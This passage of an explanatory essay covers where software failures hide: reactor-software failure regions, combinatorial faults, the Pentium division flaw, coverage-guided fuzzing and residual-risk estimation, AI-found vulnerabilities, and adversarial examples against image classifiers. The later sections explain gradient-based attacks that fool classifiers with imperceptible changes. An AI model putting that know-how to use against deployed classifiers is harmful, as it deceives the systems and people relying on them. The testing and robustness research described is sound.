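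One of the reactor faults affected a signal that warns when an input is out of range. The program raised this signal if any of several checks found a problem, so the signal still came on correctly when another input was out of range. The failure region therefore excluded values near the upper and lower limits of the other inputs. As in the electricity bill, extreme values hid the fault, which showed only when the other inputs were in their normal range.

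Bishop gives theoretical reasons to expect contiguous failure regions in other programs too. But he acknowledges that the reactor application was fairly simple, and that many of its faults were large ones found during development. These large faults may not resemble the ones that remain when software is put into use.

### Why a large failure region can go unnoticed

The inputs to a control system usually change only a little from one program cycle to the next. Bishop's earlier experiments on the reactor programs compared inputs drawn independently at random on each cycle with inputs that followed a random walk, each moving by a small random step per cycle.

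The overall share of cycles that failed was very similar for independent inputs and for a random walk. With independent inputs, the chance of failure was the same on every cycle, but in the random walk it fell the longer the program had run without failing, because the inputs had probably drifted away from the failure region.

This effect can be large. In one simulation, the failure region filled 10% of the input space, and the inputs followed a random walk, moving by at most 3% of their range per cycle. Independent inputs would have given an average of nine successful cycles between failures. With the random walk, the expected number of successful cycles after leaving the failure region was more than 100. After 100 successful cycles, the expected number of further ones was more than 1,000, and it eventually rose above 5,000.

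The program can fail on the next cycle only if its inputs are already within one step of the failure region, so the wait for a failure depends on the step size and the region's surface area rather than its volume. Bishop estimates that, after a long period without failure, the expected wait is inversely proportional to the surface area and to the square of the step size, so halving the step size makes the wait about four times as long.

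If the inputs changed slowly, a long trial without failures is therefore weak evidence that the failure region is small. Bishop gives the example of aircraft software that might run for a long time in straight and level flight, then fail when the pilot has to abort a landing. In Bishop's model, faster change makes failures start more often and end sooner, but doesn't raise the overall share of cycles that fail. So a failure during rapid change may only mean that the inputs reached a region that had been there all along, even though investigators might reasonably blame the unusual conditions.

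### Combinations of ordinary values

Suppose a microwave oven fails when the power is set to High and the timer to 20 minutes. Both settings are ordinary, and either may work well with other settings. This failure requires two conditions to hold at once. The example comes from *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004), which counted how many such conditions it takes to trigger a failure.

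Kuhn and colleagues compiled data on failures in several kinds of software. Among 109 medical device recalls that gave enough detail to analyse, testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex needed four conditions. In bug reports for the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions were enough to trigger more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. They also analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and again found none that needed more than six.

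Testing all pairs of input values was less effective for the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, where it found over 80% of some types of bug but only about half of the engine and interface bugs. The limit of six variables has held up better. According to *Our Research Program*, a page from NIST, the US standards agency where Kuhn works, all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved six variables or fewer.

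To see how rare such failures can be, take a device with 20 settings, each of which has ten equally common values. If the settings vary independently, failures that need particular values will occur this often:

| Settings that must have particular values | Share of inputs that fail |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A failure can therefore be as rare as one in a million even when every value involved is common. Such a failure is in the interior of the input distribution by the extreme-value definition but may be at the edge by the combination definition.

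Testers can search for these failures without looking for strange values. The device has 10²⁰ possible inputs, but each test covers many combinations of values. Kuhn and colleagues report that one tool covers every pair of values in 180 tests, and they estimate that about 20,000 tests would cover every combination of four values. Covering every combination of six would take at least a million tests.

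For medical devices, the counts cover only 109 of 342 recalls because the rest did not contain enough information. Failures that need many conditions are harder to reproduce and explain, so they may be more common than the counts suggest.

A low count also does not mean that the values were ordinary. Kuhn and colleagues mention the warship USS Yorktown, which was disabled after someone entered a zero in a database field and the software tried to divide by it. They also mention the Ariane 5 rocket, whose software failed because the rocket's horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's. That velocity was extreme for Ariane 4 but normal for Ariane 5, so whether the failure was at the edge depends on which rocket's flights define the distribution.

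Kuhn and colleagues were surprised to find that failures in released products did not clearly need more conditions than failures during development. The medical devices were already in use, yet most of their flaws were simple. Kuhn (2012) later suggested that the number of users might matter, because people find and report the simple faults first. Medical devices had far fewer users than web browsers and servers. If this explanation is right, the failures left in very popular software will increasingly need an unlucky combination of values.

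### The Pentium division flaw

In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that his computer gave a wrong answer for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441. The cause was a flaw in Intel's Pentium processor. Intel eventually agreed to replace the faulty chips, at a cost of $475 million. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the flaw to a table on the chip with 2,048 cells.

The Pentium divided numbers by a method similar to long division, producing one base-4 digit of the answer at a time. It used the first few bits of the divisor and of the current remainder to look up each digit in a table. The digits ranged from −2 to 2, so if one was slightly too high or too low, the next could correct it. Cells that the designers thought no division would reach contained 0. But five cells that a division could reach also contained 0 instead of 2, and later digits could not correct an error of that size.

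Intel said that a script had failed to copy the five entries. *Intel's $475 million error* disputes this, based on a reconstruction of the table from the pattern of transistors on the chip. It finds 16 missing entries, 11 of which have no effect, and concludes that Intel used the wrong formula for the line between used and unused cells. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, also found that this line was one position too low. So the flaw was a misplaced boundary, but it was inside the chip, where someone choosing numbers to divide would not see it.

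Each division looked up about 34 digits. If every lookup had been equally likely to land on any cell, about 8% of divisions would have given a wrong answer. The actual error rate for random numbers was about 1 in 9 billion, because a division reached a faulty cell only after a rare series of coincidences in the way the chip added numbers.

These coincidences required particular divisors. The engineer Coe, who worked out the chip's method from its wrong answers, found that the divisors at risk were just below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27, or one of these numbers doubled or halved any number of times. Edelman (1997) proved in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* that, in binary, these divisors have six ones in a row at a certain position. About 1 in 200 random divisors fits this description, and only about 1 in 44 million divisions by such divisors fails.

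Nicely's number is 18,391 below 3 × 2³⁸. Coe found a much larger error, about one part in 16,000, in the chip's answer to 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727. This divisor is one less than 3 × 2²⁰. The chip divides the same number correctly by 3,145,728.

These are failure pockets, and they do not lie at extreme values. Pratt points out that the errors do not depend on the exponents of the two numbers, which set their overall size. Very large and very small numbers were therefore no more likely to fail than medium-sized ones with the same leading digits. Testing the largest and smallest numbers the chip could handle would have been no more likely to reveal the flaw than testing medium-sized ones.

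The failure rate depended heavily on the numbers being divided. Pratt took whole numbers below 100, subtracted a millionth from each, and divided them by one another. About 1 in 400 of these divisions had an error of at least one part in a million, more than 20 million times the overall error rate for random numbers. Computers often produce numbers just below an integer when they round.

This made it hard to agree on how serious the flaw was. Intel estimated that an average user would see an error once every 27,000 years, which corresponds to about 900 random divisions a day. According to Pratt, a chip that only divided random numbers would make an error about every 75 minutes. IBM, which sold Pentium computers but also had a competing processor, suggested that customers could see errors every few days. *Intel's $475 million error* mostly agrees with Intel, because IBM's examples seem chosen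 to trigger the flaw and only Nicely appears to have noticed it in actual use.

Pratt argues that tests meant to exercise every part of a system can miss a cell that designers believe is unreachable, because they will not write a test to reach it. Random tests do not depend on that belief. At an error rate of 1 in 9 billion, testers would need about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing an error, but the Pentium could perform that many in under four hours, not counting the time needed to check the answers. Intel's own testing found the flaw in May 1994, several months before Nicely noticed it, but the chip was already on sale.

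## What fuzzing reaches and what it misses

Random tests can reach inputs that a program's designers never considered, but finding a flaw as rare as the Pentium's takes billions of tests. Fuzzing automates random testing and, in its most popular modern form, uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes it as repeatedly running a program on generated inputs that may be malformed. Miller and colleagues proposed the technique in 1990, according to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025). Fuzzers mostly check for crashes and memory errors, such as a program writing outside the memory it has reserved, so testers do not need to know the correct output for each input.

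A fuzzer's results depend on how many of its inputs get past the program's checks, and on whether it receives any signal when it comes closer to a fault. Fuzzers produce many inputs that no ordinary user would send, but strange inputs alone find few faults, so the success of fuzzing does not by itself support searching the edge first.

### The coverage-guided loop

A blackbox fuzzer records only what the program does from the outside, such as whether it crashes. A coverage-guided fuzzer, also called a greybox fuzzer, records which parts of the code ran as well. It makes each new test by slightly changing an existing input, as Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2016) explain in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing As Markov Chain*. It works in a loop:

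1. Pick an input from a saved collection, which usually starts with a few valid examples called seeds.
2. Mutate it, for example by changing or deleting a few bytes at random.
3. Run the program on the result, and record which code it reaches and whether it crashes.
4. Save the input if it reached new code, and otherwise discard it.
5. Go back to step 1.

"New code" usually means a new branch, a direction the program can take at a point such as an `if` statement. AFL and LibFuzzer, the two fuzzers that Böhme and Falk (2020) studied in *Fuzzing*, also save some inputs that take a known branch more often than before.

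Starting from a valid input helps a fuzzer reach code beyond the parser. Suppose a calculator accepts only two two-digit numbers with one of the four arithmetic signs between them, such as `12+34`. Five random bytes form a valid calculation about once in 27 million tries. The other inputs fail during parsing, when the program works out the input's structure, so they test little except the code that rejects bad input. But if a fuzzer starts with `12+34` and changes one byte at random, about 3% of the results are new valid calculations. One with a division sign reaches the division code, so the fuzzer saves it and can make further changes to it.

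Invalid inputs can also get past the parser. For example, `12/00` has the right form but no answer, and the error appears only when the program tries to divide.

Some fuzzers avoid the parsing problem by using a grammar, a set of rules that describes the valid format. All their inputs can then reach the deeper code. But a fuzzer that generates only valid inputs cannot find faults in how the program handles invalid ones, which may be what an attacker sends.

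### One value in four billion

Suppose a program runs part of its code only if a 32-bit number in the input equals 1,735,289,188. A fuzzer that picks the number uniformly at random will take about 4.3 billion (2³²) tries on average to hit that value, or about 33 days at 1,500 tries a second.

The number consists of four bytes, each with 256 possible values. If the program compares all four at once, a guess with three correct bytes takes the same branch as a guess with none, so the fuzzer discards both. If the program instead compares one byte at a time, and each match leads to a new branch, the fuzzer saves any input that gets the first byte right and moves on to the second. If the positions of the four bytes are known, the fuzzer needs an average of 256 random tries for each, or 1,024 in total, which takes less than a second.

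If the fuzzer has to pick the byte at random from a 1,000-byte file, it needs about 1,000 times as many tries. That is still only about a million, which takes 11 minutes.

The required value lies well inside the range from 0 to 4,294,967,295. A uniform random search would take as long to find this value as to find either endpoint. A tester who tried the smallest and largest values would find an endpoint almost immediately but still miss the required value. The branch is hard to reach because a nearly correct guess produces no feedback.

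### Running a line without exposing its fault

A fuzzer cannot find bugs in code that it cannot reach, as Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reachable Coverage*. Fuzzers that explore more code also tend to find more bugs, according to earlier research cited in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*. But many faults appear only when the program is in a particular state, meaning that its variables hold particular values.

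If the calculator crashes when it divides by zero, `12/34` runs the faulty line without crashing. Coverage feedback then stops helping, because `12/04` is one digit closer to a crash but runs the same code, so the fuzzer discards it. A fuzzer that changed two bytes at once would need about 650,000 tries to get from `12/34` to `12/00`. If the feedback rewarded each zero and the fuzzer built on the inputs it saved, it would need about 1,900 single-byte changes.

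The same arithmetic would apply if the calculator crashed on a divisor of 57. Full coverage therefore means every line has run at least once, but perhaps in only a few of its possible states.

A fuzzer also misses faults that don't cause a visible crash. If the calculator answered 47 to `12+34`, the fuzzer would record a successful run. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) calls crash detection "sound but not complete", because the crashes are real failures but other failures go unnoticed.

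### Old flaws that AI systems found

In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported using the model Claude Opus 4.6 to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker might exploit. Some of the projects had already been through millions of hours of fuzzing. The team confirmed more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities, a few decades old. In April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a similar search with a newer model. Four flaws from the two reports show how varied the triggering inputs can be.

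| Software | Kind of input that triggers the flaw | Does it need an extreme value? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CGIF (GIF images) | image data that gets longer when the program compresses it | not in any single pixel |
| OpenSC (smart cards) | card data that meets many conditions and produces an overlong piece of text | only in the combined length |
| FFmpeg (video) | a frame divided into tens of thousands of slices | yes |
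| OpenBSD (operating system) | a network message with a number far outside the range of genuine connections | yes |

The CGIF flaw is a larger version of the calculator's problem. The library's programmers assumed that compressed data would always be smaller than the original, which is almost always true. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues note that tests covering every line and branch could still have missed the flaw, because triggering it takes a very specific sequence of operations. In OpenSC, by contrast, fuzzers had rarely run the faulty line, because an input must meet many conditions to reach it. Claude found the OpenSC flaw by searching the code for functions that programmers often misuse.

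The FFmpeg flaw had been open to attack since 2010, and Carlini, Cheng and colleagues report that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it. Real video uses only a handful of slices per frame, so the input that triggers the flaw, with tens of thousands, is at the edge by the extreme-value definition. But the video must otherwise be valid, and a randomly damaged one would probably fail to parse long before it contained that many usable slices. Coverage feedback also does little to steer a fuzzer toward adding more slices. An edge-first search would have found this flaw only if testers had thought to vary the number of slices.

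These results have some outside confirmation. PiunikaWeb (2026) quotes FFmpeg's official account as saying of Anthropic, "there are real patches they sent". Google Project Zero (2024) describes a similar case from 2024, in which Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in the database engine SQLite and the developers fixed it the day they received the report. Google's researchers then tried to find the same flaw by traditional fuzzing and failed, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*.

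We cannot estimate from these examples what share of old flaws need extreme inputs. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities from the April search were still unpatched when Anthropic published its report, so the company described only a few that it found particularly interesting. Both searches concentrated on memory errors, partly because these are easy to confirm. Fuzzing had already removed many of the flaws that fuzzers find easily, so the remaining ones were likely to be hard for fuzzers whether or not they were at the edge of the input distribution. Honest users are very unlikely to send any of the four inputs in the table, so these flaws matter mainly because of attackers.

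### Estimating what remains undiscovered

When a fuzzer has run for a day without causing a crash, it is unclear whether running it longer would find anything. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats this as a problem in ecology. Ecologists who catch insects in a rainforest will miss many rare species, but they can use their sample to estimate how much they have missed. In *STADS*, each test input is treated as an insect, and its species is the path it takes through the program and whether the program crashes.

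The chance that the next input belongs to a new species is roughly:

species seen exactly once ÷ number of inputs run

This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during their wartime work on German naval codes, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*.

Suppose a fuzzer runs ten inputs. Five take path A, three take path B, one takes path C and one takes path D. Two paths have appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is 2/10, or 20%. This is because two of the ten inputs, the ones that took C and D, would each have taken a new path if run after the other nine.

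Böhme ran AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, and recorded these figures:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs run | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Expected wait for a new path | about 1.5 minutes | about 15 minutes |

AFL found no crashes. A new kind of crash would also count as a new species, so Böhme uses the estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals one. If the tests were independent, 124.8 million runs without a crash would give a simpler and tighter upper bound of about 1 in 42 million, with 95% confidence. But AFL's tests are not independent, and each new path it finds may make a new crash possible, so the rate at which it finds paths is useful even when it has found no crashes.

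The Good–Turing estimate is a probability under the fuzzer's own input distribution, which covers only the inputs that AFL can generate from its seeds and mutations. That distribution is usually very different from the deployment distribution, so the estimate is not a failure rate in real use. An image that AFL produces once in a million tries might be common among the photographs people upload, or might never occur among them.

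Böhme also estimated the total number of paths that AFL could find, based on how many paths had been seen exactly once and how many exactly twice. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, an estimated 77.6% of the total, which implies a total of about 6,400. After a week it had found 5,392, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. If the later estimate is right, the earlier one was about 18% too high.

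### The cost of each new discovery

Böhme and Falk studied the effect of using more machines by analysing more than four years' worth of computing time from fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. They found that with twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same flaws in half the time. But each additional flaw found in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines again, so the number needed grows exponentially.

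Suppose a program has a series of flaws, and random inputs trigger the first once in 1,000 tries, the second once in 10,000, the third once in 100,000, and so on. A machine that runs 100,000 inputs an hour will trigger the third flaw about once an hour. Ten machines will trigger it about every six minutes but need about an hour to reach the fourth, and a hundred machines need about an hour to reach the fifth. Adding machines makes the first few flaws much quicker to find again, but each new flaw takes ten times as many inputs to find as the last.

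For one set of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, Böhme and Falk calculated that 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. They divided the recorded times by 512 instead of running 512 machines, and assumed that the machines could share discoveries instantly, so new discoveries would take more machine time in practice.

They also give a hypothetical example in which Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new, then uses 100 times as many machines and finds five critical bugs. After Google fixes these, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find at most five more in a month.

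This pattern is an average, and individual programs can differ from it. For Wireshark, a network analysis tool, 64 machines would have covered no more branches in 45 minutes than eight would. For libxml2, which processes structured documents, progress suddenly sped up as the number of machines rose. The curve depends on how rare the remaining flaws are, and my calculation above assumes that they are spread evenly from common to extremely rare.

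The effort needed to find a flaw also depends on how the fuzzer generates its inputs, because flaws that are rare under one method may be common under another. Random mutations seldom reached the faulty line in OpenSC, but a search for commonly misused functions led straight to it. When discoveries slow down, then, the current method is running out of flaws it can find easily, but other methods may still find many more.

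### When guided search breaks the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the chance of hitting each species stays the same throughout the search. This is true of a blackbox fuzzer, but a guided fuzzer changes these chances whenever it saves an input. In the equality check, a random number has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right. Once the fuzzer has saved an input with three correct bytes, a random change to the remaining byte has a 1 in 256 chance of being right. Researchers call the resulting error in the estimate adaptive bias.

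Suppose a fuzzer runs a billion inputs without getting past a certain check and has seen every path it found more than once. It then gets past the check, and the next 1,000 inputs reveal 50 new paths, each seen once. The chance that another input finds a new path is now around 5%, but the Good–Turing estimate is only about 1 in 20 million, because it divides those 50 paths by all the inputs so far, including the billion run before the fuzzer got past the check.

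Something similar happened during the libjpeg-turbo run. After 10 minutes, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements, and Böhme's method predicted that coverage would reach 71.7% by 15 minutes. It reached 83.3%. Most of the other predictions for this program were within one percentage point. Böhme concluded from tests on six programs that the estimators worked well despite the bias.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the residual risk in guided fuzzing. An engineer who stopped when the estimated risk became acceptable might have needed to fuzz for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk fell to that level.

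The estimate can also be too high, even for a blackbox fuzzer, if testers count pieces of code instead of whole paths. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in which the hundredth input takes a rare route through about 1,000 pieces of code that no earlier input had reached. The number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. They instead count the inputs that reach at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate becomes 3%. In tests on eight programs, this reduced the typical error to about a fifth.

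Even after Lee and Böhme adapted their method for guided fuzzing, its estimates were typically about 30 times too high. An older estimator's results were typically more than 2,000 times too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

One proposal is to wait until the fuzzer has reached most of the code it can reach, when feedback should make less difference. The suggested sign of this is that the number of code elements seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. In Böhme's run, which counted paths, AFL had not reached this point after 24 hours. It had seen 95 paths once and 42 twice. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) describe a plan to test the proposal by comparing guided fuzzers with random ones, and by using artificial programs with a known amount of reachable code.

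## Adversarial examples and errors close to ordinary inputs

Fuzzers struggle when a nearly correct guess produces no feedback, but an attacker who has a copy of an image classifier rarely has this problem. The classifier gives each category a probability, and the attacker can calculate how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower those probabilities. The attacker can use this information, called the gradient, to alter a correctly classified photograph until the classifier gets it wrong, often with changes too small for people to see. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example.

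Adversarial examples are hard to place at the edge of the input distribution or inside it. They differ from ordinary images only by tiny changes, which puts them inside the distribution if we measure by distance. But a camera is unlikely to produce that exact pattern of changes, so they may also lie outside the distribution of natural photographs.

### Pockets next to ordinary images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every network and every image they tested.

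"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by randomly sampling the inputs around an image. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hard for people to read, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

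Some of the pockets were right next to training images, and different networks shared some of them. Images altered to fool one digit classifier also fooled a smaller one 20% of the time, while somewhat stronger random noise never did.

Szegedy and colleagues compared errors to the rational numbers, which can be written as fractions, to explain how errors could be so rare and yet so close to every input. A number picked at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being rational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects that this analogy doesn't explain why a network would learn a rule with such a strange pattern of errors.

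*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simpler explanation. It argues that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too much like linear functions, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. If an attacker shifts each of 150,000 pixel values very slightly in the direction that favours the wrong answer, the effects add up to a large change in the total, whereas random shifts mostly cancel out. On this view, the errors may lie across a fairly smooth boundary that passes close to the image, rather than in isolated pockets.

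### Two accounts of where they lie

Researchers have since proposed two main explanations for adversarial examples. One is that the attack pushes an image off the data distribution, into a part of the input space where training did not constrain the network's output. The other is that adversarial examples are ordinary errors that happen to lie near correctly classified images.

If all adversarial examples are outside the input distribution, honest users will almost never encounter them, and they add to the total failure rate only when someone attacks the system. If they are ordinary errors, some may occur in normal use, and an attack is a quick way to find failures that random testing would take a very long time to reach.

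Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a recent version of the first account in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They examined the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a category such as "cat". To sample from this set, they started with random noise and followed the gradient until the network classified the image as a cat with at least 90% confidence. For a standard network, the resulting images still looked like noise.

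They then estimated the number of independent directions in which these images vary. For small CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 pixel values, the images that the network classified as cats varied in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of a category varied in only about 10. The images classified as cats therefore extend in nearly every direction of the input space, and almost none of them look like cats to a person. Any photograph of a dog is likely to be close to one of them.

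The same pattern appeared in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The images CLIP matched to a string of gibberish were as varied as those it matched to "a photo of a bedroom".

If this account is right, networks with smaller sets should be harder to attack. Salvatore and colleagues found this correlation across 18 networks, but it doesn't show that the size of the set causes the vulnerability. Their method also starts from noise, so the results describe the set as a whole, which is mostly noise, and don't rule out errors among realistic images.

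In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave an explanation that fits neither account neatly. They altered training images slightly so that a network would misclassify each one, then relabelled the images to match the network's mistakes. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats, for example. But a new network trained only on these images did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled test images.

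The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify cats in ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features, because they are predictive but a small change can reverse them. Training a network only for accuracy favors using them. A dog photograph with faint cat patterns may never occur naturally, which would put it at the edge of the input distribution, but the network fails on it because it learned to rely on those patterns from ordinary images inside the distribution.

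### Why rare errors in noise imply nearby errors

Some simple mathematics supports the second account. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) compared errors on images with random noise to errors found by an attacker.

Suppose a model correctly classifies a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has n = 150,528 values, three per pixel. We add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each value. We assume that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance d from the photograph.

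1. A noisy copy fails if the noise carries it across the boundary, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters.
2. That part is a weighted sum of the n random amounts, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. It therefore follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many values the image has.
3. If 1% of noisy copies fail, then d must be 2.33σ, because 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean.
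4. The noise as a whole is much longer. As with the Gaussian samples described earlier, its typical length grows with the square root of the number of values, so a typical noisy copy lies about σ√n, or 388σ, from the photograph.

In general, the distance to the nearest error is d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where μ is the error rate in noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A 1% error rate among noisy images 388σ away implies an error 2.33σ away, about 167 times closer. If σ is a tenth of the range from black to white, an attacker needs to change pixel values by an average of about 0.15 levels on a 256-level brightness scale.

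Making the errors rarer does surprisingly little to push them away:

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the boundary | How much closer than a typical noisy copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 1.28σ | 303 times |
| 1 in 100 | 2.33σ | 167 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72σ | 104 times |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 82 times |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ | 65 times |

This explains how a network can withstand heavy random noise but fail under a tiny deliberate change. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that this combination may be a fundamental feature of classifiers with high-dimensional inputs.

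Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula works. For each test image, they found the amount of noise at which the model misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used an attack to look for the nearest error. For most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to the error they found was close to the flat-boundary prediction.

In one example, a network misclassified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The noisy copies were about 31 units from the original. The formula predicted a poodle error 0.246 units away, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack targeting any wrong label found an error only 0.024 units away, so the poodle errors alone would have overstated the distance to the nearest error.

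By a related theorem, if 1% of noisy copies fail, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of an error, whatever shape the set of errors has. A flat boundary is the best case, since any other shape with the same error rate puts errors at least as close to the typical noisy copy. The theorem does not directly bound the distance from the clean photograph to an error, only the distances from noisy copies.

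Ford and colleagues also drew two-dimensional slices of the input space through a clean image, an error found with random noise, and an error found by an attack. In the slices they highlight, both errors were in the same connected region. Most of that region was far from the clean image, among heavily distorted images, but one side came very close to the clean image. The slab-shaped failure regions that Bishop found in the reactor software can also include both edge and interior inputs.

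This means that testers may find failures most easily on inputs far from those where failures matter. If 1% of noisy copies of an input fail, testing about 300 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing an error without an adversarial attack. But this test doesn't show what share of failures in use come from such noisy inputs.

### Errors that stay on the data surface

Nobody can say exactly which photographs belong to the distribution of natural images. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by inventing a task in which the distribution is known. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere the point is on.

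They trained a network on 50 million random points, tested it on 20 million more, and found no errors. They put its error rate at less than 1 in 10 million, although the usual 95% upper limit for a test of this size is about 1 in 7 million.

They then attacked the network, moving the point back onto its sphere after each step so that any error they found was within the data distribution. Because the distribution is uniform over each sphere, the error was also exactly as likely as any other point there. On average, the nearest error the attack found on the inner sphere was only 0.18 from a random point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

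Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors on a sphere have to be close in this way. Errors are as far as possible from other points when they form a single round cap. But in 500 dimensions, nearly all points lie close to the equator whose pole is the cap's centre, wherever the cap is. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where μ is the error rate and n is the number of dimensions.

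For an error rate of 1 in 10 million, this limit is about 0.23. Doubling the distance would require an error rate of about 1 in 10²⁵. In the networks whose error rates Gilmer and colleagues could measure, errors were about as far away as the geometry allowed.

Density is the same everywhere on the sphere, so these errors are not in a low-density region. But a cap is extreme along one direction. A cap that contains one in 10 million points starts about 5.2 standard deviations from the centre along its own axis. A tester who knew that axis could find the errors by trying extreme values along it. In 500 dimensions, though, there are infinitely many directions, and the failing points look ordinary along almost all of them.

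A simpler network shows how a classifier can be wrong in many directions and still almost never fail. In effect, it rotates a point, squares each of its 500 coordinates, multiplies each square by a coefficient, and adds the results. If the total is less than 1, it assigns the point to the inner sphere. The network makes no errors if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1.

After training on a million points, the rule had 325 of its 500 coefficients outside this range. Gilmer and colleagues nevertheless estimated its error rate at about 1 in 10²⁰. A typical point's length is spread over all 500 coordinates, so coefficients that are too high cancel those that are too low. The rule fails on points whose length is concentrated along the wrong coefficients, which random sampling practically never produces.

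Nearby errors are avoidable on this task, because the theorem applies only when some errors remain. With 50 million training points, the simpler network learned a perfect rule. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another near-perfect solution that withstands attack. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. A classifier that links points less than, say, 1.5 apart connects the inner points to one another and leaves the outer ones isolated, and a small change to a point doesn't affect this.

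### How far the geometry applies to photographs

On real images, the rarity of errors is less closely tied to their distance from ordinary images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors for handwritten digits that covered 1% of images but was, on average, 6.59 units away from an image. An actual network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 units away. The network's errors were therefore much closer than its error rate required, so better training could move them farther away without making them rarer.

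Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the broader theory that high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable. One well-known theorem of this kind assumes that the images in each category are spread fairly smoothly over the space of possible images. The researchers estimated the share of that space that real categories occupy and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as resolution increases. With estimates like these, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is negative and therefore uninformative, since a probability can't be below zero.

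But attacks got easier at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures, shrinking the same images to four sizes. They measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool one CLIP-based classifier on 90% of the seed photographs it had classified correctly. The change needed at 400 by 400 pixels was a tenth as large as at 64 by 64.

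The total length of the change roughly doubled, but the attack could spread it over 39 times as many values, so each one changed less. This is a weaker form of the effect in the noise calculation. If the length had stayed constant, the mean squared change would have fallen by a factor of 39. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes mainly from the geometry of the data or from the way neural networks are built.

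### Searching a known distribution of images

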